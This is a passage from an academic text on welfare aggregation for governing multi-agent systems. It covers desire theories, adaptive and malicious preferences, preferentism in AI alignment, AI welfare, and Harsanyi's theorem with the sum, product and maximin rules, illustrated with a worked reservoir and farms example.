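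Heathwood's simpler answer is that eating the pie is good in itself for the man who wants it, but it leaves him worse off overall because the illness that follows frustrates so many of his other desires. This keeps the theory tied to preferences people actually have. Governance that relied on fully informed preferences would have to estimate them, since nobody's behaviour reveals them directly.

People form adaptive preferences by adjusting what they want to what they can get, and better information doesn't correct this. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made these preferences central to debates about welfare. Suppose farm C has had so little water for so long that its owner has stopped wanting more, and has a utility of 5 in every state. The sum for *s*1 rises from 20 to 24 and the product from 84 to 420, though the farm's crops are as poor as before. Even the minimum no longer counts against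 *s*1, because it is now 5, the same as in *s*2 and higher than in the other two states. No choice of welfare function corrects this, because the fault is in the utilities themselves. A governance that could influence what people want could also raise its score easily by teaching them to expect less.

Other preferences are malicious. Suppose 4 of farm A's 12 units in *s*1 come from its owner's wish to see farm C struggle. Without them the sum for *s*1 is 16, which is less than the 17 for *s*2, so the malice decides the outcome. Harsanyi thought that a governance should leave such preferences out, even though he held that a person's preferences are the ultimate criterion of that person's good. In a 1986 essay, Goodin called this filtering "laundering preferences". Laundering is compatible with the desire theory, because one can accept that satisfying a cruel desire benefits the person who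 has it and still deny that anyone else should help satisfy it. But the governance then maximises only the part of the agents' total good that it counts as morally acceptable, and the utilities don't supply the moral standard needed to identify that part.

Ronald Dworkin objected to a wider class of preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people should get. He argued that counting external preferences makes a person's weight depend on how much others like or respect that person. For example, if the owners of farms A and B are friends, 4 of farm B's 7 units in *s*1 might come from B's owner wanting A's owner to prosper. Farm A's success is then counted twice in the total, once through each farm, while farm C's is counted only once because its owner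 has no such friend. Without the 4 units, *s*1 again falls to 16 and *s*2 has the higher total.

External preferences may not belong in a measure of well-being at all. In an example from Derek Parfit, someone meets a seriously ill stranger, hopes for a cure and never hears of the stranger again. If the stranger recovers, it is hard to see how the recovery makes the well-wisher's life better. But a father who wants his son to do well at school seems to benefit when the good report arrives. Excluding every external preference would remove much of what parents and friends care about most, while including them all leads to Dworkin's double counting.

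Laundering does not help with Robert Nozick's utility monster, a being that gains more from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Suppose a fourth farm, D, would have a utility of 100 if it took all the water, leaving the other farms with 0. Maximising the sum then means giving D all the water, even if D is perfectly well informed and wishes nobody harm. If the utilities are a program's rewards, such a monster is easy to dismiss, because anyone can create one by multiplying the rewards by a thousand. Nozick's case is harder because he stipulates that the monster really does benefit that much. Parfit replied that we can't imagine a life so much better than ours, and so should not rely on our reactions to it. That weakens the example, but anyone who defends maximising the sum must still accept that such a monster, if it existed, should get the water.

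### Pleasure and objective goods

The main alternatives to the desire theory are hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for people and only pain is bad for them, and objective-list theories, according to which things such as friendship, knowledge and health are good for people whether or not they want them.

Hedonism helps little with the hard cases. If farm C's owner is content with a trickle of water, hedonists must agree that the owner is doing well. They must also count the pleasure people take in cruelty. In his best-known objection, Nozick imagines a machine that gives its users any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels from the inside.

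The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a choice between eighty years as a human being and a much longer life as a barely sentient oyster. On Bentham's view, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration. If the human life has an average intensity of 100 and the oyster's has 0.01, the oyster's life is worth more once it lasts over 800,000 years. John Stuart Mill avoided this result by holding that some pleasures are better in kind than others, so that no amount of the lower sort can match the higher. If he is right, pleasures cannot simply be added up, even within a single life, and governing a multi-agent system will take something more complicated than one number per person.

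Objective-list theories give a better account of farm C, because its owner still lacks security and a decent income even after ceasing to want them. These theories may also limit the utility monster, if there is a ceiling on how healthy or knowledgeable anyone can be. They are less convincing when a person truly has no interest in an item on the list. Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that knowledge does not benefit such a person as that it does. The governance must also decide what goes on the list, which is the kind of decision the desire theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

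None of these theories makes premise 4 true of the numbers a governance normally has. Choices are good evidence of well-being when people know their options, have not given up hope of better ones and are choosing for themselves. Doctors treat patients' reports of pain similarly, as important but sometimes misleading evidence.

### The critique of preferences as a target

The same issue has become prominent in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the field's dominant approach "preferentist". It treats people as maximisers of a utility function and requires an AI system to satisfy the preferences of its user, or the combined preferences of many people. They object that people form preferences by applying more basic values, such as fairness or beauty, to a particular choice, and that some values may not trade off against each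 other at all.

This last possibility means that a person may have no utility function. Suppose someone cannot say whether she would rather farm or teach. If the two were exactly equal for her, a small bonus for teaching would make her prefer it, but often it does not. Giving each job a single number cannot represent this, because unequal numbers imply a preference and equal numbers imply that any improvement to one job would create a preference. A governance system that assigns numbers anyway will steer her towards one career even though she has no preference between them.

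Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish preferences about one's own life from judgements that take everything into account, including what is morally right. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, but the same users might think copyright holders should have a veto. Adding up their answers about enjoyment may be a fair way to estimate their immediate welfare, but it isn't a fair way to find out what they think the chatbot should do.

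They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, negotiated among the people affected, and treat elicited preferences only as information about what matters. They accept simple reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Sharing out water may be similar when only a little more profit is at stake, but less so when a family might lose its farm.

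It is harder to establish how common the preferentist approach is in practice. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant. But the sample came from papers citing four influential works, three of them explicitly about learning from human preferences or feedback, so a high figure for preferences was likely from the start. Some of the coding was also uncertain, with pairs of readers agreeing about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. The finding that most papers did not identify whose values they meant is the most relevant to governance, because total utility cannot mean much until someone has decided whose utility to include.

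### Agents, principals and outsiders

The principle that governance should serve the agents settles whose utility counts only when the agents are the people with something at stake. Often the agents are programs that act for principals, and other people may have a stake as well. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, distinguish principals from other stakeholders, who have an interest in a system but make no decisions in it. Their example is the transfer of a patient, in which the nurse and the physician are principals but the patient generally is not. Governance that added up only the decision-makers' utilities would give the patient no weight.

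The number of agents can also differ from the number of people they serve. A bus with forty passengers is one vehicle, so governance that minimises the average journey time per vehicle gives the forty passengers together the same weight as one motorist. Conversely, a single principal that runs many programs gets extra weight if each program counts equally.

Suppose Ana has 1,000 delivery drones, and Ben and Chi have one each. The governance can send all the drones either along a river or over a village, where the noise would lower each of the 20 residents' utility by 1 unit. Assume all numbers are on the same scale and each owner's benefit is the average reward of that owner's drones.

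| | River route | Village route |
|---|---|---|
| Each of Ana's 1,000 drones | 2 | 1 |
| Ben's drone | 1 | 9 |
| Chi's drone | 1 | 9 |
| Each of 20 villagers | 0 | −1 |
| **Sum per agent (drones only)** | **2,002** | 1,018 |
| **Sum per principal** | 4 | **19** |
| **Sum for principals and villagers** | **4** | −1 |

If we add up utility over drones, the river has the higher total because Ana has so many of them. The village has the higher total if we count each owner once, since Ben and Chi gain 8 units each there and Ana loses 1. Including the villagers puts the river ahead again. All three totals are simple sums, and they differ only in whose utility they include.

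Counting per agent also rewards anyone who splits one program into many, a form of Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many. Counting per principal removes this advantage if the governance can find out who owns each program, but it also requires a rule for combining the rewards of several programs into a measure of their owner's benefit. Averaging is right if Ana's drones are all competing for the same parcel, but it greatly understates her stake if each delivers a separate parcel and she profits from every one. As Murukannaiah and colleagues note, one agent may act for several principals, so the governance may also have to divide a single program's gains among them.

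Some principals are organisations, such as the farm businesses in the reservoir example, and philosophers disagree about whether a group can have well-being of its own. If it can't, farm A's 12 units must represent the benefit to the people who depend on the farm, and the governance should take into account how many of them there are.

The villagers raise a different problem, because the drone authority does not govern them. One could include everyone affected in the community, as utilitarians do, but that replaces the principle of serving the governed with a more general duty to promote well-being. Or one could keep the community small and forbid the authority to impose serious burdens on anyone outside it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that AI assistants should promote their users' interests only within limits that protect other people. Such a limit could rule out the village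 route however much Ben and Chi would gain from it.

### Whether software agents have interests of their own

Much of this assumes that a drone's software has no welfare and matters only because of how it affects its owner and other people. That is surely right for the drones, and few people would dispute it for programs that learn to choose a road in a traffic simulation. People disagree more about advanced AI systems.

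In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would soon be conscious, or capable of sophisticated planning and reflection about their own goals, and that either might be enough to make their interests matter morally. They did not claim that any existing system met these conditions. They recommended that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

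In 2025 Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini went further, arguing that on leading theories of mind and well-being, some existing AI systems have well-being, and that a system might have it without being conscious. Hedonism requires feelings, but on a desire theory it may be enough that the system really wants something, and an objective list might include achievement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now includes AI, with a "perhaps", among the things a single account of well-being might cover. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, took the opposite view in an essay the same year. He saw no good evidence that current systems are conscious and argued that companies should avoid building AI that merely seems conscious.

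Other work from 2025 concerns what AI systems prefer. Smart and colleagues quote Mazeika and colleagues, who report that as language models become more capable, their choices increasingly look like those of an agent maximising a utility function. Smart and colleagues reply that this is hardly surprising, since developers train the models with methods based on the same theory of choice. Coherent choices show only that a utility function can represent a model's behaviour. They don't show that anything is good or bad for the model, just as farm A's choices don't show how well off it is.

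If some AI systems do have interests, their rewards would still be a poor measure of them. A developer chooses rewards to get useful work out of a system, much as an employer sets bonuses, and doubling the rewards would not double the system's welfare, just as it does not double P's. Counting per principal would also become unfair, because it gives a program no weight of its own. But if each copy of a program counted separately, whoever could make the most copies could again dominate the total, and there would no longer be grounds to dismiss the copies as mere representatives of their owner. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), consider minds of this kind that might also gain far more well-being than people do from the same resources. Under a governance that maximised the sum, each such mind would be a case of Nozick's utility monster, and its owner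 could run as many copies as they could afford.

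## Harsanyi's theorem: from unanimous preference to a weighted sum

Premise 5 of the argument for welfare is that one number can combine the utilities of all the agents. The sum, the product and the minimum can each do this, so anyone who favours the sum needs a reason. Harsanyi (1955) gave the best-known reason in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He proved that if a governance weighs risks consistently and is indifferent whenever all the agents are indifferent, its objective must be a weighted sum of their utilities plus a constant.

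Earlier utilitarians had mostly assumed that utilities should be added. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) notes that Mill and Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. Many economists of Harsanyi's day had given up on adding because they doubted that anyone could measure utilities or compare them between people, and *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018) describes him as going against the prevailing view.

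### The axioms

The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to states. A water board chooses between lotteries when it sets a pumping rule before knowing how much rain will fall. One rule might have a 70% probability of leading to *s*1 and a 30% probability of leading to *s*3. Harsanyi assumes that everyone agrees on these probabilities.

He assumes that each agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the governance's preferences do so too. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list four:

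- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If *L* is at least as good as *M*, and *M* is at least as good as *N*, then *L* is at least as good as *N*.
- **Independence.** If *L* is better than *M*, adding the same chance of some third lottery to both does not change this. For example, an agent that prefers *s*2 to *s*1 also prefers a coin toss between *s*2 and *s*4 to a coin toss between *s*1 and *s*4.
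- **Continuity.** No outcome is infinitely better than another. For example, farm A would give up *s*2 for a gamble between *s*1 and *s*3 if the chance of *s*1 were above 3/7, and would keep *s*2 if it were below.

These are the consistency conditions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, so each agent and the governance have a utility whose expected value ranks the lotteries. Pareto indifference connects the agents' utilities to the governance's. It requires the governance to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every agent is. The governance therefore cannot prefer the fifth reservoir state to *s*3, since the farms' utilities are the same in both and only the water level differs. Anyone who rejects welfarism because it ignores such differences can reject Pareto indifference too, and the theorem then does not apply.

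For everyone else, there are weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and a constant *b* such that, for every lottery *L*,

*u*(*L*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*L*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*L*) + *b*,

where *u*ᵢ(*L*) is agent *i*'s expected utility and *u*(*L*) is the governance's. Harsanyi had the agents' preferences in mind. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome and let the utilities represent what is better for each agent instead, which leaves the mathematics as it was.

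### Why the governance has to add

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof uses little more than coin tosses. Suppose a board can give each of two farms, A and B, a new pump, and each farm cares only about its own pump. The board considers two ways of allocating the pumps by coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint toss** | Both farms get a pump | Neither farm gets a pump |
| **Split toss** | Only farm A gets a pump | Only farm B gets a pump |

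Each farm has a 50% chance of a pump in either case, so both farms are indifferent and the board must be indifferent too. If *V* is the board's utility, this means that

½*V*(both) + ½*V*(neither) = ½*V*(A only) + ½*V*(B only).

The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can set *V*(neither) to 0. The board's value for both is then the sum of its values for each alone: *V*(both) = *V*(A only) + *V*(B only).

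We can see where the weights come from by considering a benefit smaller than a new pump. Suppose farm A values a second-hand pump exactly as much as a 40% chance of a new one. If farm B gets nothing either way, both farms are indifferent between A getting the second-hand pump and A getting the chance. The board must therefore value A's second-hand pump at 0.4 × *V*(A only). In general, if we measure each farm's utility on a scale from 0 for no pump to 1 for a new one, the board's utility is *V*(A only) times A's utility plus *V*(B only) times B's.

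This version assumes that the board can combine any outcome for A with any outcome for B. Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983 that Harsanyi's own proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. The reservoir doesn't allow every combination, since no available state gives farm A 12 and farm C 4.

The theorem holds anyway. By Pareto indifference, the governance's utility for a lottery can depend only on the farms' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each farm's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two, and so is the governance's. The same goes for any other odds. A function that behaves like this cannot curve, so it must be a weighted sum of the farms' expected utilities plus a constant. But without free combination, more than one set of weights may fit.

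### The water level as a weighted sum

The conclusion sounds as if it should exclude a governance that cares only about the water level. In the reservoir example it does not. In all four states, the water level in per cent equals

195 − 15·A + (10/3)·B − (55/3)·C,

where A, B and C are the farms' utilities.

| State | Constant | −15·A | +(10/3)·B | −(55/3)·C | Water level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
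| *s*1 | 195 | −180 | +23.3 | −18.3 | 20 |
| *s*2 | 195 | −120 | +20 | −55 | 40 |
| *s*3 | 195 | −75 | +13.3 | −73.3 | 60 |
| *s*4 | 195 | −60 | +10 | −55 | 90 |

Any other numbers in the last column would also have had a solution, because the four states give four equations in four unknowns (three weights and a constant). Pareto indifference doesn't constrain the governance's preferences here, because no two different lotteries over these states give all three farms the same expected utilities, so the farms are never unanimously indifferent.

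With *n* agents, this generally happens whenever there are at most *n* + 1 states. In a traffic model with 1,000 drivers and 500 possible states, almost any objective could thus be written as a weighted sum. The theorem becomes restrictive when there are more states. For the fifth reservoir state, the formula gives 60 instead of 90, and no other weights can fix this because *s*3 has the same utilities as the fifth state but a different level.

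The formula is flawed because its negative weights for farms A and C count their gains as losses, and farm B's positive weight doesn't make up for that. Every farm prefers *s*3 to *s*4, but the formula scores *s*4 thirty points higher. The strong Pareto principle, extended to lotteries, excludes objectives like this because it requires a positive weight for every agent. A slightly weaker principle that forbids the governance to prefer *t* to *s* if no agent does excludes negative weights but allows weights of zero.

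Harsanyi's 1955 theorem used only the indifference condition, so the weights could be negative, although he suggested the strong form in a footnote. The ethical case for a recognisable welfare objective therefore depends heavily on the Pareto principle, and less on the mathematics of lotteries than the theorem's reputation suggests.

### What fixes the weights

Positive weights rule out *s*4 but allow any of the other three states. If farms A and B each have a weight of 1, the governance chooses *s*1 if farm C's weight is below 2.5, *s*2 if it is between 2.5 and 5, and *s*3 if it is above 5. So all three Pareto-efficient states maximise some weighted sum, and someone can prefer *s*3 without rejecting Harsanyi's axioms.

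A weight has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards it multiplies, so equal weights alone don't settle how much each program counts. If program P's rewards are doubled, for instance, a governance can cancel the change by halving P's weight. The theorem allows this, and it does not imply that rewards should be added up as their owners wrote them.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights from a further principle, impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of well-being, they are equally good. Suppose farm A is at level *v* and farm B at level *w*, and the two then change places. If the total must stay the same, then

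*u*_A(*v*) + *u*_B(*w*) = *u*_A(*w*) + *u*_B(*v*).

Equivalently, moving A from *w* to *v* adds as much to the total as moving B from *w* to *v*, so one utility function works for everyone. But applying the principle requires knowing when two agents are at the same level, which their choices don't reveal.

Harsanyi thought that a rational governance acts as if it had made such comparisons, much as a rational gambler acts as if every event had a probability. Any governance with positive weights does act this way, since it will give up some of farm A's utility for enough of farm C's, but the rate at which it trades them may not be fair.

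Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, try to set the weights without judging who is better off. They want a rule that works for every possible set of preferences, satisfies expected utility theory and the strong Pareto principle, and is anonymous, meaning that the result stays the same if agents swap preferences. They prove that no such rule also meets two conditions from Kenneth Arrow's work. The first is that preferences about unavailable options must not affect the ranking of available ones, and the second is that removing an available option must not change the ranking of the rest.

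Peitler and Schlag weaken the condition on the menu. The ranking now has to stay the same when an option is removed only if every agent is indifferent between that option and some lottery over the remaining ones. If there are at least 2*n* + 4 conceivable options (ten for three farms), exactly one rule satisfies their axioms. It rescales each agent's utility so that the agent's worst option on the menu gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds the results with equal weights.

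| State | Rescaled sum, full menu | Rescaled sum without *s*3 |
|---|---|---|
| *s*1 | **2.00** | 2.00 |
| *s*2 | 1.92 | **2.25** |
| *s*3 | 1.38 | – |
| *s*4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The governance chooses *s*1 when all the options are available, but *s*2 when *s*3 is removed. Without *s*3, farm C can get at most 3, so its gain from *s*1 to *s*2 counts as 1 instead of 2/3. Peitler and Schlag consider this sensitivity to the available options legitimate, because what counts as a fair outcome may depend on what else is feasible.

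One of their own examples, taken from David Pearce, is a problem for this rule. Four children would each get 1,001 toys under option *x* and 1,000 under option *y*, while a fifth child would die a painful death under *x* and be cured under *y*. If these are the only options, the same rescaling that left the hospital alerts tied with the wallpaper gives each child a utility of 1 for the option that is better for them and 0 for the other, so *x* wins by four to one.

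Peitler and Schlag prove a second theorem that avoids the result. It keeps the condition on available options, weakens the one on unavailable options, and rescales utilities over all conceivable outcomes. If those include outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one toy more or less barely changes the rescaled utilities, and *y* wins. But whoever lists the conceivable outcomes influences the weights.

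*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) avoids comparing strengths of preference by combining the agents' choices. The agents choose partly at random, and whenever all of them would choose one policy more often than another, the governance must do so too. This can justify judging a price change by its effect on the median consumer instead of its average effect. However, the method yields a rule for how often to choose each policy, so it can't provide the single ranking of states that Oesterle's governance utility needs.

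### The impartial observer

Two years before the theorem, Harsanyi sketched a different argument in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). He imagined an observer who must choose a state for a society in which she has an equal chance of being each member. She can't favour herself, because she doesn't know who she will be. Harsanyi proposed that the morally better state is the one she would prefer in this position.

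If the observer satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, she values a state at the average of the utility she would get from being each person in it. With a one-third chance of being each farmer, her expected utility is 6.67 in *s*1, 5.67 in *s*2, 4.33 in *s*3 and 3.33 in *s*4, so she chooses *s*1. The average ranks states the same way as the sum if the number of agents is fixed.

The calculation assumes that the three farms' numbers are on her scale. Harsanyi later made explicit an assumption that partly justifies this. He assumed that when she imagines being the owner of farm A, she takes on that owner's tastes, including the owner's attitude to risk. Her utility for being that owner is then the owner's own utility, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. To find the multiplier for each farm, she has to compare being farm A's owner in *s*1 with being farm C's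 owner in *s*3.

The weights thus come from her comparisons. A second observer, equally impartial and well informed about the farmers' tastes, might make different comparisons and choose *s*2. Equal chances keep an observer from favouring anyone because of who they are, but she must still judge how much a farmer's loss matters to that farmer.

One can also ask why a self-interested choice under ignorance should settle what is morally better. John Rawls later used a similar device but reached a different conclusion, because his parties are not allowed to rely on probabilities and so focus on the worst position they might end up in. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's version has to accept that sacrificing one person for others is morally like a single person taking a risk that turns out badly. Farm C's owner, who never agreed to take the risk, might reject that comparison.

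### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

Amartya Sen and, later, the economist John Weymark objected that the governance might not be maximising welfare even if all the axioms are true and the weights are equal. The utilities in the theorem only describe how an agent ranks lotteries, so farm A's utilities of 12, 8 and 5 don't show that moving from *s*2 to *s*1 does its owner 4/3 as much good as moving from *s*3 to *s*2.

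Total utility and total well-being can rank outcomes differently if it is reasonable to be cautious with one's own well-being. Let each agent's utility be the square root of its well-being, and compare an outcome in which two agents have well-being of 25 and 0 with one in which each has 9. Total well-being is higher in the unequal outcome, at 25 against 18, but total utility is higher in the equal one, at 6 against 5. The governance in Harsanyi's theorem therefore ranks the equal outcome higher. This ranking is prioritarian, meaning that it gives more weight to a gain in well-being the worse off the person who receives it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem ties our attitude to inequality to the correct attitude to risk, so that neutrality about risk yields utilitarianism and caution yields priority for the worse off.

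Harsanyi replied that Sen was refusing to call a utilitarian objective by its name. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), Greaves agrees that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but argues that he was right to see nothing substantial in it. She compares well-being to the size of parcels. We can tell which of two cubic parcels is bigger, but "twice as big" might mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which. Greaves thinks that before decision theory, it was similarly indeterminate what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice another. Harsanyi was therefore free to define this precisely in terms of lotteries, and on that definition the good is a weighted sum of well-being. She accepts that this establishes only weighted utilitarianism.

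Sen has a good answer if people can compare gains without thinking about gambles. A farmer may be able to say that getting out of debt improved her life more than buying a second tractor did. If her comparisons are consistent enough, they yield a measure of well-being that does not depend on lotteries, and we can then check whether her utilities match it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe this method and several others, such as asking how many years in one condition are worth one year in another. Greaves would say that several rival measures support her view, since nothing singles one out. Whether they do depends on how much the measures disagree in practice.

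They also consider closing the gap by arguing that neutrality about risk is correct. A coin toss that would either double a person's well-being or reduce it to zero would then be just as good for her as keeping what she has. Broome finds this implausible at first sight, and most people would agree. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that, since impartiality requires the same attitude to risk for everyone, neutrality may be privileged because it is symmetric. But the shared attitude could equally be cautious.

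The dispute matters less to a governance than to a utilitarian. On either view, if the axioms are right, the governance should maximise a weighted sum of the agents' utilities over lotteries. Sen denies that this sum measures total welfare. If Greaves is right, it does, but only because we have decided to use the word "welfare" that way. That decision can't give the governance an additional reason to maximise the sum.

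### Fair chances and equal outcomes

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying the independence axiom to a society. Suppose the board has one pump to give away, farms A and B need it equally, and giving it to A is exactly as good as giving it to B. The board can also toss a coin to decide. Its utility for the toss is ½*V*(A only) + ½*V*(B only), which equals its utility for giving the pump to A without a toss. Yet most people would think the toss better, because it gives farm B a fair chance.

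A defender of the axiom can say that the outcomes are not the same. If farm B loses a fair toss, it has no complaint, but if the board simply picks A, B has been passed over. Once this difference is included in the description of the outcomes, the board can prefer the toss without violating independence. But if being passed over is bad for B, its utility should reflect that, and the theorem applies as before. If B cares only about pumps, its utility without one is the same in both cases, and a board that distinguishes between them violates Pareto indifference instead of independence.

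Diamond's view also faces an objection about what happens after the toss. Suppose the coin favours A. The board again faces a choice between giving the pump to A and tossing a coin. If tossing was better before, it seems that the board should toss again, and so on for ever. Diamond's supporters can answer that B has now had its chance. This is sensible, but it makes the value of an option depend on what happened earlier. A ranking of states can capture that only if each state contains a record of its past.

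The impartial observer faces a version of the same problem. Suppose A gets the pump for certain and the observer has a 50% chance of being A. Now suppose she knows she is A, and a coin decides who gets the pump. Her chance of getting the pump is the same in both cases, but everyone has a chance only in the second. Grant, Kajii and colleagues show that requiring her to be indifferent between lotteries over identities and lotteries over outcomes forces her to ignore fairness and differences in people's attitudes to risk. With that requirement, they derive Harsanyi's utilitarianism.

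Other egalitarians accept independence and reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. They prefer the joint toss for two pumps to the split toss, because after the joint toss neither farm is ahead of the other. A defender of Harsanyi can object that the joint toss is no better for either farm, since each has a 50% chance of a pump either way. An egalitarian may reply that the farms are indifferent only because they don't yet know the result. The board knows in advance that whichever farm loses the split toss will have a complaint that nobody would have after the joint toss, even though it can't say which farm that will be. A water board that holds this view can still apply the Pareto principle to final states, so it would reject *s*4, but it would not have to rank options by a weighted sum of the farms' utilities.

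### Unanimity that rests on different beliefs

So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities. Suppose farms A and B disagree about where the water is as they consider a new well. If it lies to the north, A will gain 4 units of utility and B will lose 6. If it lies to the south, B will gain 4 and A will lose 6. Farm A is 90% sure the water is in the north, and farm B is 90% sure it is in the south. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3, so both want the well, and under the Pareto principle the governance should drill. But wherever the water is, the two farms together will lose 2.

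Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The farms agree about what to do only because they disagree about the facts, and at least one of them is badly misinformed. In the 1990s he proved that the problem is general. As Peitler and Schlag report his result, if agents differ in both beliefs and tastes, a society cannot both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility using its own probabilities. A similar conflict arises when agents discount the future at different rates.

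Greaves mentions Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's diagnosis that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. One remedy, which goes back to work by Gilboa and colleagues in 2004, is to apply the Pareto principle only where everyone accepts the same probabilities. The governance can then keep the weighted sum, but it needs its own estimate of where the water is. This suits a water board with better instruments than the farms have. It is less attractive if the governance is a learning algorithm that forecasts no better than the agents do, since it would override their unanimous wish based on a guess.

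### Agents who reserve judgement

The completeness axiom is doubtful for people like the woman who could not say whether she would rather farm or teach. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) represent such an agent by a set of utility functions. The agent considers one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If two functions rank the lotteries in opposite orders, the agent reserves judgement.

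Danan, Gajdos and Tallon had earlier extended Harsanyi's theorem to this setting. Under the usual Pareto principle, each utility function that the governance uses must be a weighted sum of utility functions, one from each agent. But the governance may leave out most of the possible combinations, so it could become fully decided on questions that leave every agent undecided.

Kurata and Nakamura therefore add a principle that covers reserved judgement. Suppose farm A prefers a new pumping rule to the old one, while farms B and C cannot compare the two. The ordinary Pareto principle does not apply, but none of the farms judges the old rule at least as good as the new one. Under the added principle, the governance must not judge it at least as good either. Kurata and Nakamura assume that there is at least one pair of outcomes that every function of every agent ranks the same way. They then prove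 that the added principle holds exactly when, for every combination of the agents' functions, the governance has a function that is a weighted sum of the functions in that combination, with no negative weights and at least one positive one. If the agents all share the same set of functions, the two principles together force the governance to adopt that set.

The result allows for people's uncertainty, but it usually leaves the governance uncertain too, so premise 5 fails and no single number ranks the states. A governance could still be fully decided if it copied a fully decided agent. If farm A has only one utility function, the governance can adopt it and give farms B and C a weight of zero in every combination. This satisfies both principles, but few people would say it serves all three farms.

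### When the governance nearly respects unanimity

A governance might also depart from the Pareto principle only slightly. For instance, it might add up the farms' utilities and include a bonus of up to half a unit for a full reservoir, which would occasionally override a unanimous preference, but only a weak one. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) shows that such an objective must be close to a weighted sum. The paper still assumes that the agents and the governance satisfy expected utility theory, but relaxes the Pareto condition by a margin ε. If every agent considers *x* at least as good as *y*, the governance may still prefer *y*, but by no more than ε on its own utility scale. This condition holds exactly when some weighted sum of the agents' utilities plus a constant, with no negative weights, lies within ε/2 of the governance's utility everywhere.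 In the reservoir example, ε is at most 0.5, so the objective lies within 0.25 of such a sum.

For finitely many states, the distance to the nearest such sum is half of the largest violation. The water-level objective's largest violation is between *s*2 and *s*4, where farms A and B prefer *s*2, farm C is indifferent, and the objective puts *s*4 ahead by 50 points. The nearest weighted sum is therefore off by 25 points in at least one state, and 35 + 10·C is off by that much in three of the four. This is a poor approximation on a scale that runs only from 20 to 90.

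It also gives farms A and B no weight, and any positive weight for either would make the fit worse. Nascimento shows more generally that approximately respecting the strong Pareto principle does not guarantee positive weights, so an objective that does so can still be close to a weighted sum that leaves some agents out.

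## Sum, product or minimum: choosing a social welfare function

Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to add up utilities, but only to those who accept its axioms about risk, and it does not determine the weights. A governance told to maximise social welfare could also follow other formulas. The table gives the best-known ones and the state each selects for the three farms.

| Function | Formula | Choice |
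|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | *u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ | *s*1 |
| Nash product | *u*₁ × … × *u*ₙ, with all utilities positive | *s*2 |
| Maximin | min(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) | *s*3 |
| Leximin | Compare the lowest utilities, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on | *s*3 |
| Prioritarian sum | *g*(*u*₁) + … + *g*(*u*ₙ), where *g* rises ever more slowly | Depends on *g* |

Under the sum, a unit of utility counts equally whoever receives it. The product is named after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in 1950 to analyse bargaining, and it gives equal weight to equal proportional changes. In the move from *s*2 to *s*1, farm A's utility rises by a half, farm B's rises by a sixth and farm C's falls by two thirds. This multiplies the product by 3/2 × 7/6 × 1/3 = 7/12, so the product falls even though the sum rises.

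Maximin ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off agent. People associate it with Rawls, although he applied it to shares of goods such as income and opportunity, not to utility, and gave basic liberties priority over it. Maximin ranks *s*2 and *s*4 equally because the lowest utility is 3 in both. This tie violates the strong Pareto principle. Leximin avoids the violation by comparing the second-lowest utilities when the lowest are equal, so it ranks *s*2, where the second-lowest is 6, above *s*4, where it is 3.

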